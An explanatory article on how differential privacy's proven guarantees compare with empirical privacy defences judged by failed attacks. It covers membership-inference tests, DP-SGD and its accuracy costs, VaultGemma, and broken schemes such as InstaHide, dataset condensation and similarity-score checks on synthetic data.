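# Empirical privacy defences and differential privacy: what attack tests and proofs each show

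## Two ways to claim that personal data are protected

Differential privacy and empirical privacy defences are two approaches to protecting the people whose data go into a published statistic or a machine learning model (a program that learns patterns from examples). Differential privacy, or DP, is a mathematical property of the procedure that turns the data into the published result, and a developer can prove that a procedure has it. An empirical defence has no such proof. Its developers run known attacks against the protected model and offer the attacks' poor performance as evidence that the defence works. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two approaches is about how strong that evidence is.

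### What a table or a model can give away

A hospital that wants to share what it has learned from its patients could publish tables of counts or release a model trained on patient records. Either can expose individuals even if it contains no names.

Suppose an insurer knows that Mr X is in a hospital's database. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) points out that two totals are enough to reveal whether he has the sickle cell trait: the number of people in the database who have it, and the number of people not named X who have it. Each total may cover thousands of patients, but the difference between them is 1 if Mr X has the trait and 0 if he doesn't.

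In an early real case from genetics, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that they could detect one person's DNA in a mixture from many people, even when that person contributed less than 0.1% of the total. At the time, medical researchers were publishing how common each genetic variant was among patients with a given disease, assuming that such averages were safe. Dwork and Roth explain that anyone with a person's genetic data could, in theory, use these averages to work out whether that person was among the patients and therefore had the disease. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, ended public access to the frequency data from studies they fund.

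A model leaks personal data by a different route. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the histories of 228,508 hospital patients, each written as a sequence of diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results and procedures. The model predicts the next event in a history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Someone who knows the first part of a patient's history can enter it, and if the model has memorised that patient's record, it may return the patient's own later diagnoses.

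Researchers classify these attacks by what the attacker wants to learn. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and tries to infer a missing field, such as a psychiatric diagnosis. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover whole records.

Membership is sometimes the mildest of these, but that depends largely on who is in the dataset. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, note that the attacker must already know a good deal about the person, and that a successful attack adds facts such as where the person received care. They conclude that detecting membership does not by itself show a privacy risk, especially where the hospital has stripped identifiers from the data. But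 Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, give the case of a model trained only on patients with one infectious disease, where membership reveals the diagnosis. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same point about a study of a rare disease.

Attribute inference is hard to test because a model that has learned some medicine will guess well about people it has never seen. Stibbe and colleagues therefore compared 300 patients with a depression diagnosis from the training data with 300 from a held-out group. For each patient, they gave the model just enough of the history to match no other patient in the training data, with no mention of depression, and had it write 20 continuations. At the model's best point in training, depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for held-out patients. The similar rates make this look like ordinary clinical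 prediction, though an attacker who saw only the first figure might think the model had leaked something.

### The membership inference game

Most evaluations of privacy defences use membership inference, partly because it is simple and stronger attacks build on it. Following a practice from cryptography, researchers define it as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who stands in for the hospital. Salem and colleagues collected the many versions in the literature. A common version runs as follows.

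1. The challenger draws a training set at random from the population and picks one further record, the target.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads the target joins the training set, and on tails it stays out.
3. The challenger trains the model on the resulting set.
4. The attacker receives the target record and access to the model, but does not see the coin.
5. The attacker guesses heads or tails.

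The details of the attack game vary. One version in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) fixes a single record and uses two models, one trained with the record and one without, and a coin flip decides which model the attacker gets. The game measures the risk to an average patient if the target is picked at random, but if the attacker picks the target, it measures the risk to the most exposed patient, who is usually atypical.

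An attacker who ignores the model wins half the time. Researchers therefore often report the attacker's advantage, which is twice the win rate minus one, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means never being wrong. Training lowers a model's error on its training records, so the simplest strategy is to measure the error on the target record and say "in" if it is low. Stronger attacks, such as the likelihood ratio attack, also use shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to learn how the target model behaves with and without a record.

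However, a win rate combines two kinds of mistake, which can obscure how reliable an attack is when it flags someone. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that an attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. If an attack flags 40 of 1,000 patients who were in the data and 1 of 1,000 who were not, its TPR is 4% and its FPR is 0.1%. The attack misses nearly all members and its win rate is barely above one half, but 40 of the 41 patients it flags were in the data.

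An attack's average accuracy can hide harm to a small group of users. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* with two imaginary attacks. One is certain about a known 0.1% of users and guesses blindly about everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, 0.1% or less. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026) describes the same pattern in medical models, where membership attacks came close to perfect success for individual patients although the overall result barely differed from guessing.

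These numbers mean little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can see and can do. If the hospital keeps the model on its own server and answers queries, the attacker has black-box access and sees only the outputs. These might include a probability for every possible diagnosis or just the top answer, and the number of queries might be capped. If the hospital lets others download the model, the attacker has white-box access and can also inspect its internal parameters. Most membership attacks also assume that the attacker has background knowledge in the form of data resembling the training data, and a sceptic can fairly ask whether a real attacker would.

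### Defences that rest on failed attacks

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, divide defences into provable and empirical ones. An empirical defence (or heuristic defence, which means the same) is a privacy protection with no formal guarantee, which people judge by how well known attacks do against it. Its attraction is utility, meaning how well the protected model or statistic does its job. Provable protection tends to cost accuracy, and the developers of empirical defences hope to keep the accuracy and still stop any attacker they are likely to meet. The main families are these:

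- Changes to the training loss, the error score that training pushes down, keep the model from fitting its training records too closely.
- Masked confidence scores hide or scramble the probabilities that a model reports, while leaving its top answer in place.
- Distillation trains a "teacher" model on the private records and then a "student" model on the teacher's answers, and the developer releases only the student.
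- Synthetic data are artificial records from a generator that learned from the real ones, or from a model of them.
- Text scrubbing deletes names, dates and other identifiers from documents before training.
- Minimum group sizes, as in k-anonymity, require that at least k people in a published table share each revealing combination of attributes, such as age and race.

DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model with differential privacy, counts as an empirical defence when the developer adds too little noise for the guarantee to be meaningful.

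Scrubbing is probably the defence that hospitals find most natural, but it does little against membership inference, which exploits differences in how a model treats records it has seen and doesn't need names. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) tested a classifier that assigned diagnosis codes to clinical notes and was trained only on scrubbed notes. The attack reached an advantage of 0.47 and an AUC of 0.79. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. Cutting the notes from 4,000 tokens (word fragments) to 1,500 lowered the advantage to 0.39, but it also lowered the classifier's own score from 0.71 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

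*Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* (2024) describes a test of distillation using a simple membership attack. The attack had an AUC of 0.71 against a teacher model that its developers had deliberately overfitted to oncologists' notes. Against the student, the AUC was 0.55, with a confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.66, which is compatible with guessing. But the student had failed to learn from this teacher and gave the same output for every input. A model like that cannot leak, so the failed attack is weak evidence about students that work.

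### The definition of differential privacy

Dwork and Roth define differential privacy without mentioning any attack. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is any procedure that turns data into something public, such as a program that adds noise to a count or one that trains a model. It must involve chance, because any useful deterministic procedure gives different outputs for some pair of databases that differ in a single row. An attacker who has narrowed the possibilities to that pair can then learn the row from the output.

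D and D′ are neighbours, meaning they are the same database with and without one record. The unit of privacy is what counts as one record, and NIST's glossary entry *unit of privacy* equates it with the choice of definition for neighbouring datasets. If a hospital chooses one admission as the unit, a patient with ten admissions gets a weaker privacy guarantee than a patient with one.

S is any set of possible outputs, for instance all the models that would lead an insurer to reject Mr X. Pr is a probability over only the procedure's random choices. It does not average over patients, so the inequality has to hold for the most unusual record in the hospital as well as for a typical one.

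One record can change the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718. At ε = 0, the record does not change the probability. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (Nanayakkara and Hullman, 2024) works through ε = 0.1, where the factor is about 1.1. Because D and D′ can swap places, the limit applies to both increases and decreases in probability.

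The last symbol, δ, allows for outcomes that break the limit, and it has to be tiny. Dwork and Roth warn that a δ of around one divided by the number of records is very dangerous, because a procedure could stay within it while publishing a few people's records in full. For 228,508 patients, that value is about 0.000004.

Randomised response, an old survey technique for embarrassing questions, is perhaps the simplest procedure that fits the definition. Each person flips a coin in private. On tails they answer truthfully. On heads they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so e^ε = 3 and δ = 0. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the person's true answer is yes. The researcher can still estimate the true share by doubling the fraction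 of "yes" answers and subtracting one half, but the coin flips reduce utility by making this estimate noisier than it would be if everyone answered truthfully.

### What a proof limits and what a failed attack leaves open

The membership game and the definition fit together directly. Take any attacker whatever, and let S be the set of outputs on which that attacker would say "in". If the target is in D and missing from D′, then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the attacker's true positive rate for that target and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false positive rate. The definition becomes

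TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

This step does not depend on how the attacker reaches a guess, so the limit holds even for attackers with unlimited computing power and access to other datasets, and for attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the limit can be too loose to help, because the right-hand side exceeds 100% when ε is large enough, and real leakage may be far below what the formula allows.

Attack experiments give a lower bound on the same quantity, because the procedure leaks at least as much as a successful attack reveals. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack did not work with the access and background knowledge the attacker had.

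The careful audit of the model of patient histories is a good illustration. Its depression test found nothing, but Stibbe and colleagues write that this does not rule out memorisation, because the prompts were short and the diagnosis could come later in a history than the model's continuation reached. They also trained a second version of the model on histories that each ended with a random label, A or B, that no medical knowledge could predict. This time they found a trace of memorisation, with an AUC for recovering the labels of 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for held-out ones. The same test recovered the labels almost perfectly from a model they had overfitted to just 1,000 patients, so it does detect strong memorisation. They conclude that there was no reliable disclosure about individual patients, but this covers only the attacks they ran. A hospital that released such a model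 would know that some faint leakage exists, but it would have no figure for the worst case, and new attacks could only raise its estimate.

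## Mathematical proof: what differential privacy guarantees and what it costs

Training a model with differential privacy makes it possible to bound the success of every membership attack before anyone has tried one. Applying the definition to the outputs that lead an attacker to guess "in" gives one bound, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, where TPR and FPR are the attack's true and false positive rates. Applying it to the outputs that lead the attacker to guess "out" gives a further bound.

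### Two limits on every membership attack

Let D contain the target's record and D′ lack it. The attacker says "out" with probability 1 − FPR when the target is missing, and with probability 1 − TPR when the target is present. Because D and D′ can swap places in the definition,

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

Solving for the true positive rate gives

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)

Every attacker has to satisfy both inequalities, so the lower of the two ceilings is the one that counts.

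If an attacker wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, and we ignore δ because it is tiny, the attacker can catch at most 0.27% of members at ε = 1 and 5.5% at ε = 4. At ε = 8, the product e^ε · FPR is 298%, which sets no limit, and the other inequality gives a maximum of 99.97%. Most of the increase happens between ε = 5, where the maximum is 15%, and ε = 6.9, where it is already 99%. The guarantee against this attacker is therefore far weaker at ε = 8 than at ε = 4.

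The inequalities also limit an attacker's average success. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) showed in *That which we call private* that the attacker's advantage cannot exceed 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ), which is 0.63 at ε = 1. They used only the e^ε · FPR inequality. Using both inequalities lowers the limit at ε = 1 to 0.46, which corresponds to a win rate of at most 73%.

A ceiling of 99.97% does not mean that such an attack exists, only that the proof doesn't exclude it.

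### Side knowledge, later processing and repeated releases

Both limits hold even for an attacker who has the training code and every patient record except Mr X's. Only the procedure's random choices keep such an attacker from working out the answer. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, analyse this "strong adversary" because any limit on it also applies to attackers who know less. The limits hold even if the attacker planted records in the training data.

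The guarantee also holds after any later processing of the output, a property known as post-processing. Let g be any operation on the released model, such as compressing it or running an attack that hasn't been invented yet. The result of g is in a set T exactly when the original output is in the set of outputs that g maps into T. The definition already covers that set, so ε and δ stay the same. An operation that uses the patient records again counts as a new release with its own ε.

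The privacy losses from separate releases add up, a property known as composition. If a hospital publishes two models from the same records, with δ = 0 for both, one patient can change the probability of the first by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and that of the second by at most e^ε₂. The probability of the pair therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). When δ is not zero, the δs add up too. Three models at ε = 1 have a combined guarantee of ε = 3, which raises the ceiling on the attacker's true positive rate at an FPR of 0.1% from 0.27% to 2.0%. Composition matters because releases that look harmless separately can reveal private information together, as the two hospital totals reveal Mr X's sickle cell trait. Empirical defences have no such rule for adding up what several releases reveal.

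Simple addition overstates the privacy loss when a procedure uses the data thousands of times, as training does, and mathematicians have found methods that give much tighter bounds. Erlingsson and colleagues trained one simple classifier with a fixed amount of noise and computed its ε in three ways, at δ = 0.00001. Simple addition gave 125, a later composition theorem gave 12.3, and an analysis based on Rényi differential privacy, a variant of the definition that suits long training runs, gave 1. The model was the same each time, and a membership attack on it caught 5.6% of members at an FPR of 5%. A developer who switches to a tighter analysis can therefore report a much smaller ε without improving anyone's protection. This is why Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, want researchers to state which accounting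 method they used.

### How DP-SGD trains a model

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step, ordinary training (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD) takes a batch of records and computes the gradient, which shows how the error on those records changes with each parameter. It then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. DP-SGD changes this so that no single record can have much effect:

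1. **Sample a batch.** The training program includes each record with a small probability q, independently of the others.
2. **Compute a gradient for each record.** Ordinary training needs only the average over the batch.
3. **Clip each gradient.** If a gradient is longer than a threshold C, the program shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is. No patient, however unusual, can now shift the sum by more than C.
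4. **Add noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients and then adds random noise to every coordinate of the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
5. **Update the model.** It divides the noisy sum by the batch size B and moves the parameters. In symbols, w ← w − η · (1/B) · (Σ clip(gᵢ) + σC·ξ), where w stands for the parameters, η for the step size, gᵢ for the gradient of record i and ξ for standard normal noise.
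6. **Account for the loss.** After the planned number of steps, a program known as a privacy accountant takes σ, q and the number of steps and returns ε for a chosen δ.

Sampling helps because a step reveals nothing about a patient who was not in the batch. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. If a step has privacy loss ε on the whole dataset, its loss on a random fraction q is ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With q = 1%, a step at ε = 1 has a loss of only 0.017. Large batches help because the noise is the same size whether the batch holds a hundred records or half a million, so in a large batch it obscures less of what the records have in common.

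The accountant usually calculates ε for an attacker who sees the model after every step, so a hospital that publishes only the final model may leak less than its ε allows. The reported ε can also be too low if the code departs from the proof. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, point out that the usual proof covers the noisy sum in step 4 but not the division in step 5. That division can make the spread of the noise depend slightly on whether the target is present, and a model with many parameters gives an attacker many measurements of that spread. They found the problem in versions of Opacus, Meta's widely used DP-SGD library, and showed that the true guarantee can be weaker than the reported one.

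### The price in accuracy

Clipping distorts the gradients, noise makes them less precise, and the privacy budget limits the number of training steps. Researchers usually measure the resulting loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, trained models on CIFAR-10 both from scratch and after pretraining on ImageNet, a large public image dataset. The table shows the models' accuracy and the protection guaranteed at each ε.

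| ε | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy after public pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 65.9% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 73.5% | 96.1% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 81.4% | 96.7% |

Models trained from scratch reach respectable accuracy only at values of ε so high that the guarantee barely limits an attacker. Progress since 2022 has been modest. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) puts the best accuracy at about 60% for ε ≈ 1 and over 80% for ε ≈ 8, against more than 99% without privacy. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reports higher accuracy at ε = 1 (64.4%) but lower accuracy at ε = 8 (72.8%).

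I would not read much into gaps of a few points. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) warns that the added randomness makes results vary considerably between runs, and that training is too slow for researchers to repeat it often. De and colleagues also tuned their training settings on the same images without counting the privacy loss from tuning, so their ε somewhat understates the total.

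Pretraining on public data nearly eliminates the accuracy lost to differential privacy on CIFAR-10, but Mokhtari and colleagues doubt that this carries over to data that need protecting. A network pretrained on ImageNet reaches 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. When they trained it on medical images at the same ε, it scored an AUC of 0.785 on chest X-rays and 0.710 on retinal scans. AUC here measures how well the model ranks patients with a condition above patients without it. Another model, pretrained on billions of web images, classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly without any training on it but did no better than chance on the retinal scans. Web photographs resemble CIFAR-10, so a good score on CIFAR-10 partly reflects what the model learned from public data.

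On the retinal scans, however, privacy accounted for only a small part of the gap between the private network and the best non-private system. The ImageNet network scored 0.808 at ε = 8 and 0.836 without privacy, while the best non-private system that Mokhtari and colleagues list scored 0.951.

### VaultGemma, a language model with a guarantee

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with one billion parameters, is the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the unit of privacy. Google reached this guarantee with very large batches of about 518,000 sequences, or some 530 million tokens, in each of the 100,000 training steps. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers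 to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without privacy.

Google's 13 trillion training tokens would fill roughly 13 billion sequences, so δ is close to one over the number of records, the size that Dwork and Roth warn about. Their worst case, a mechanism that publishes a few records in full, describes DP-SGD poorly because DP-SGD adds noise at every step. Mokhtari and colleagues add that developers can often make δ much smaller with little change in ε. Even so, this δ gives a weaker margin of safety than its tiny value suggests.

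Gemma 3 1B is the nearest comparison without privacy, and GPT-2, from 2019, shows how far back the privacy cost pushes the model.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google describes VaultGemma's performance as at the level of non-private models from about five years earlier, but its HellaSwag score is lower than that. No successor seems to have appeared. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma to argue that differential privacy works at production scale.

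The drop on TriviaQA is the steepest, which makes sense if many trivia answers occur in only a few training sequences. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of loss directly by training GPT-J, an open model whose original training data end in 2020, on Wikipedia articles from after that date. They then asked it to write articles on the same topics and had another model check each claim against the original. On AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before this training, so training at ε = 8 produced no measurable gain.

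The private model wrote false statements about things it had not learned. Ramesh and colleagues trace this to flatter predictions, in which the noise spreads probability over more possible next words. The differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 was not significant when they averaged by topic, but human checkers agreed on the direction. Among the better articles, they found support in the source for 54% of claims after ordinary training and 32% after private training at ε = 16. VaultGemma also wrote less accurately than the ordinary Gemma models.

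### What ε means for other attacks

The inequalities so far concern only membership. Kulynych and colleagues extend them to three attacks that matter under data protection rules: re-identification (in their version, singling out one person's record), attribute inference and reconstruction. The same limit applies to all three.

The argument compares the real model with an imaginary one trained without the target. The imaginary model contains nothing from the target's record, so an attacker who uses it can do no better than the baseline, meaning the best guess that the attacker could make without any release. Differential privacy restricts how far the real model can differ from the imaginary one. The attacker's chance of success on the real model is therefore at most the smaller of

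e^ε · baseline + δ and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − baseline)

These are the membership inequalities with the baseline in place of the false positive rate. Suppose an attacker wants to know which of 100 equally likely towns a patient comes from, so the baseline is 1%. The release can raise the attacker's chance of guessing correctly to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, 55% at ε = 4 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

By this measure, the proofs for many models guarantee almost nothing. Kulynych and colleagues note that an ε below 10 is a common rule of thumb in deep learning, and that at about 10 an attacker could in theory infer an attribute with more than 99% accuracy. They argue that much of this apparent weakness comes from a crude conversion of ε into attack risk. DP-SGD, for example, satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and using only one pair discards most of that information.

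The worked example is the state-level data from the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under the standard conversion, an attribute inference attack could gain more than 99 percentage points over its baseline. With the full curve, the largest possible gain is 52 points, which is still enough to raise the chance of a correct guess from one in four to three in four. But for an attacker trying to identify who has a condition that affects one person in 10,000, the gain is less than 0.001 points.

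The tighter conversion also improves accuracy, because it requires less noise for the same level of risk. In a text classification task, Kulynych and colleagues capped the attacker's gain from reconstruction at 15 points and chose the noise to match. Accuracy was 52% with the older conversion and 70% with theirs.

However, the developer chooses the baseline, and Kulynych and colleagues admit that this choice is open to abuse, because an unrealistically low baseline can make a release look much safer than it is. For public releases, they suggest quoting the worst case over all baselines, which is the 52 points for the census data.

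### What a correct proof leaves out

A valid proof can give a weak guarantee because ε is large or, less obviously, because the unit of privacy is too small. If the unit is one hospital admission, each of a patient's ten admissions can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^ε. At ε = 1, the limit for all ten together is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. They say that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better where the developer knows which data belong to whom. With web text, the developer rarely knows this. The technical report adds that Google's sampling could put the same document into the training mixture up to seven times, and that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate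 units. For a document included seven times, the guarantee weakens from ε = 2 to ε = 14.

Google tested its VaultGemma model for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and it never completed the next 50. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead used 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the non-private Gemma 2 2B. Neither result contradicts the proof, which offers little protection to text that occurs so often, such as a person's address that appears on dozens of web pages.

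The definition of a record can also leave part of each example unprotected. Rao and colleagues reach 83.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, 26 points more than De and colleagues reached when training from scratch, by protecting the images and treating their labels as public. In a hospital, that would mean protecting an X-ray but not the diagnosis attached to it. The two results have the same ε and δ but different guarantees, so the gap in accuracy doesn't show that one method is better.

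A guarantee also doesn't cover data the model saw before private training. The privacy proof for the model that scored 94.7% on CIFAR-10 covers the CIFAR-10 images but not the ImageNet images used in pretraining. This hardly matters for image benchmarks, but a language model may have memorised phone numbers from the web before its private training begins. The VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee covers only the later data.

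Finally, differential privacy limits what a person's own record adds to a release, but many harmful inferences don't need that record. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that Mr X smokes may raise his premium because of this finding. The study's results would have been almost the same without his record, so his premium would have gone up even if he hadn't taken part.

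## Informal arguments, similarity scores and partial proofs

Because differential privacy reduces accuracy so much, researchers keep proposing methods that seem private for simpler reasons, such as that nobody could recognise a scrambled picture or that no row in a published table describes a real person. Some of these methods won prizes or helped sell products before anyone seriously attacked them.

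### Scrambled images: InstaHide

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) designed *InstaHide* to let hospitals train an image classifier together without showing each other their scans. Each hospital would scramble its images before sharing them.

1. Blend a private image with a second private image and several public ones, using random weights. The strongest version blends six images in all.
2. Flip the sign of each pixel value at random. (Pixel values are centred on zero, so many are negative to begin with.)
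3. Blend the labels of the two private images with the same weights.
4. Repeat with fresh random choices for every pass over the data.

The output looks like coloured static, but a network can learn from it. On CIFAR-10, the strongest version reached 89.8% accuracy, against 94.8% without protection and 72.0% for the DP-SGD result that Huang and colleagues chose for comparison.

They argued that the scheme was secure because an attacker would have to work out which public images went into each blend. With four public images in every blend, drawn from about ten million, trying all the combinations would take around 10²⁸ attempts. They related the search to a problem that computer scientists believe to be hard, and conjectured that nobody could tell which scrambled images came from the same original. They also tried several attacks. One used a neural network to restore the flipped signs, but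 about a quarter of the pixels still had the wrong sign. They then published 5,000 scrambled versions of 100 secret images and invited people to break them.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered near-copies of all 100 images in under an hour. They took the absolute value of every pixel, which made the sign flips irrelevant. Then they trained a neural network on other images to judge whether two scrambled pictures shared a private original. It was right 91% of the time, which was enough to sort the 5,000 pictures into groups, with about 100 for each original. They worked out most of the weights from the blended labels. This left a large system of equations, in which they treated the public images as random noise rather than searching for them, and the noise largely averaged out.

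So the conjecture about matching scrambled images was false, and the hardness result did not apply, because it concerned arbitrary lists of numbers and photographs are far from arbitrary. The figure of 10²⁸ was only the computation needed for the most naive attack. Huang and colleagues had reason to distrust it, since they had shown that when an image is blended but its signs are not flipped, an attacker can find the public images in a single pass through the collection. Stronger settings would not have helped, because blending in more public images makes the noise more regular and the attack easier. Even when a hospital released only one scrambled version of each image, with four images per blend, an attacker who had the public collection identified all three public images in 69% of cases.

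Carlini and colleagues also proved a more general limit. If a model can learn to answer many unrelated yes-or-no questions from scrambled images, an attacker can use its combined answers for each image to tell two scrambled images apart. Such scrambling therefore can't provide the near-perfect secrecy that cryptographers expect of encryption, though the proof doesn't rule out weaker protection. Differential privacy doesn't offer perfect secrecy either.

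### Condensed data and "privacy for free"

Dataset condensation replaces a large training set with a much smaller artificial one, perhaps 1% of the size, which developers tune so that a model trained on it does almost as well. It was designed to save computing time. In *Privacy for Free*, which won an award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) argued that it also protects the people in the original data. They offered a proof that one real record has little influence on the final model. They also reported an experiment in which membership attacks had an advantage of 1.06% against a model trained on condensed data, compared with 92.8% against one trained on a random 1% of the real images.

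In *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) found that the second figure came from a different test. For condensation, the attacker had to classify all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of which were in the private set. For the random sample, the attacker had to classify only the few hundred images that the model had trained on, plus an equal number that it hadn't. A model memorises such a small set easily, so the attacker did well. When the random sample was put through the same test as condensation, the attacker's advantage was 1.6%, and the margin of error on the 1.06% was 1.20 points. As far as this experiment can show, condensation protects people about as well as discarding a random 99% of the data.

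Training on the condensed data also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, from more than 96% with ordinary training to 59%. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr trained the same network with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and got 61%, with a similar attack advantage of 2.8%.

Dong and colleagues also reported an "empirical ε" of 2.3. They took the logarithm of the ratio of one attack's true positive rate to its false positive rate and treated it as a guarantee. An attack can only give a lower bound on ε, and even that needs a confidence interval. To test the figure, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr built two datasets that differed in a single image, so that one class had one picture in the first dataset and two in the second. They could tell every time which dataset a model came from. If ε were 2.3, no attacker could be right more than 91% of the time.

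The proof has two faults. First, it covers a simplified version of condensation that only shifts the starting images until their average matches that of the real data. If the starting images are a random sample of the real ones, the average is already about right, so the method releases private images almost unchanged. Second, the proof assumes that training picks each possible model with a probability that falls exponentially with its total error. Ordinary training doesn't work this way, and a procedure that did would already be differentially private, whatever happened to the data beforehand. Neither the proof nor the experiment supports the claim of extra protection, though this doesn't show that condensed data leak badly in typical use.

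### Synthetic tables and the distance to the nearest real person

Vendors of synthetic data make a similar claim about tables, arguing that nobody can link a row to a real person because every row is artificial. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested this with a version of the membership game in which the attacker sees a single published synthetic table. Generators without explicit privacy protection left people with unusual records exposed. Adding differential privacy protected them but made the data much less useful.

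Vendors of synthetic data usually support their privacy claims with a similarity score, most commonly the distance to the closest record. The vendor sets aside some real records that the generator never sees, then measures the distance from each synthetic record and each held-out record to its nearest neighbour in the training data. The vendor compares the two sets of distances, typically at the 5th percentile, and the synthetic table passes if its records are no closer to the training data than the held-out ones. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) looked at twelve vendors and found that five relied on scores like this and offered no differential privacy.

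It is easy to build a table that passes the test but should never be published. One of their examples contains every outlier in the training data, each moved by a negligible amount, plus a huge number of copies of one harmless record. The copies determine the 5th percentile, so the outliers don't affect the result. An even simpler example is to publish the records that the vendor set aside. These are real people's records, but they pass because the test compares their distances from the training data with those same distances.

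The score itself can also leak information. Many vendors report how many synthetic rows exactly match a training row. An attacker who can submit a table for scoring can submit it with and without Mr X's record. If the match rate is higher with the record, Mr X was in the training data. In Ganev and De Cristofaro's experiments, this took two queries and less than a second, and it was always right. With up to 5,000 rounds of queries, they recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in full. Training the generator with differential privacy doesn't stop this, because the vendor computes the score from the raw records without adding noise.

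These attacks need access to the scoring tool, which a vendor's customers may have but someone who only downloads a published table does not. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) attacked the tables alone. Their attacker has similar data and trains 1,000 shadow models for each target. They produced more than 10,000 synthetic tables across nine combinations of dataset and generator. In seven of the nine, every table passed a strict test that combined three similarity scores, yet the attack had an AUC above 0.8 for some outliers. For one combination, they attacked every training record, not just the outliers, and the AUC was at least 0.6 for 20% of the records.

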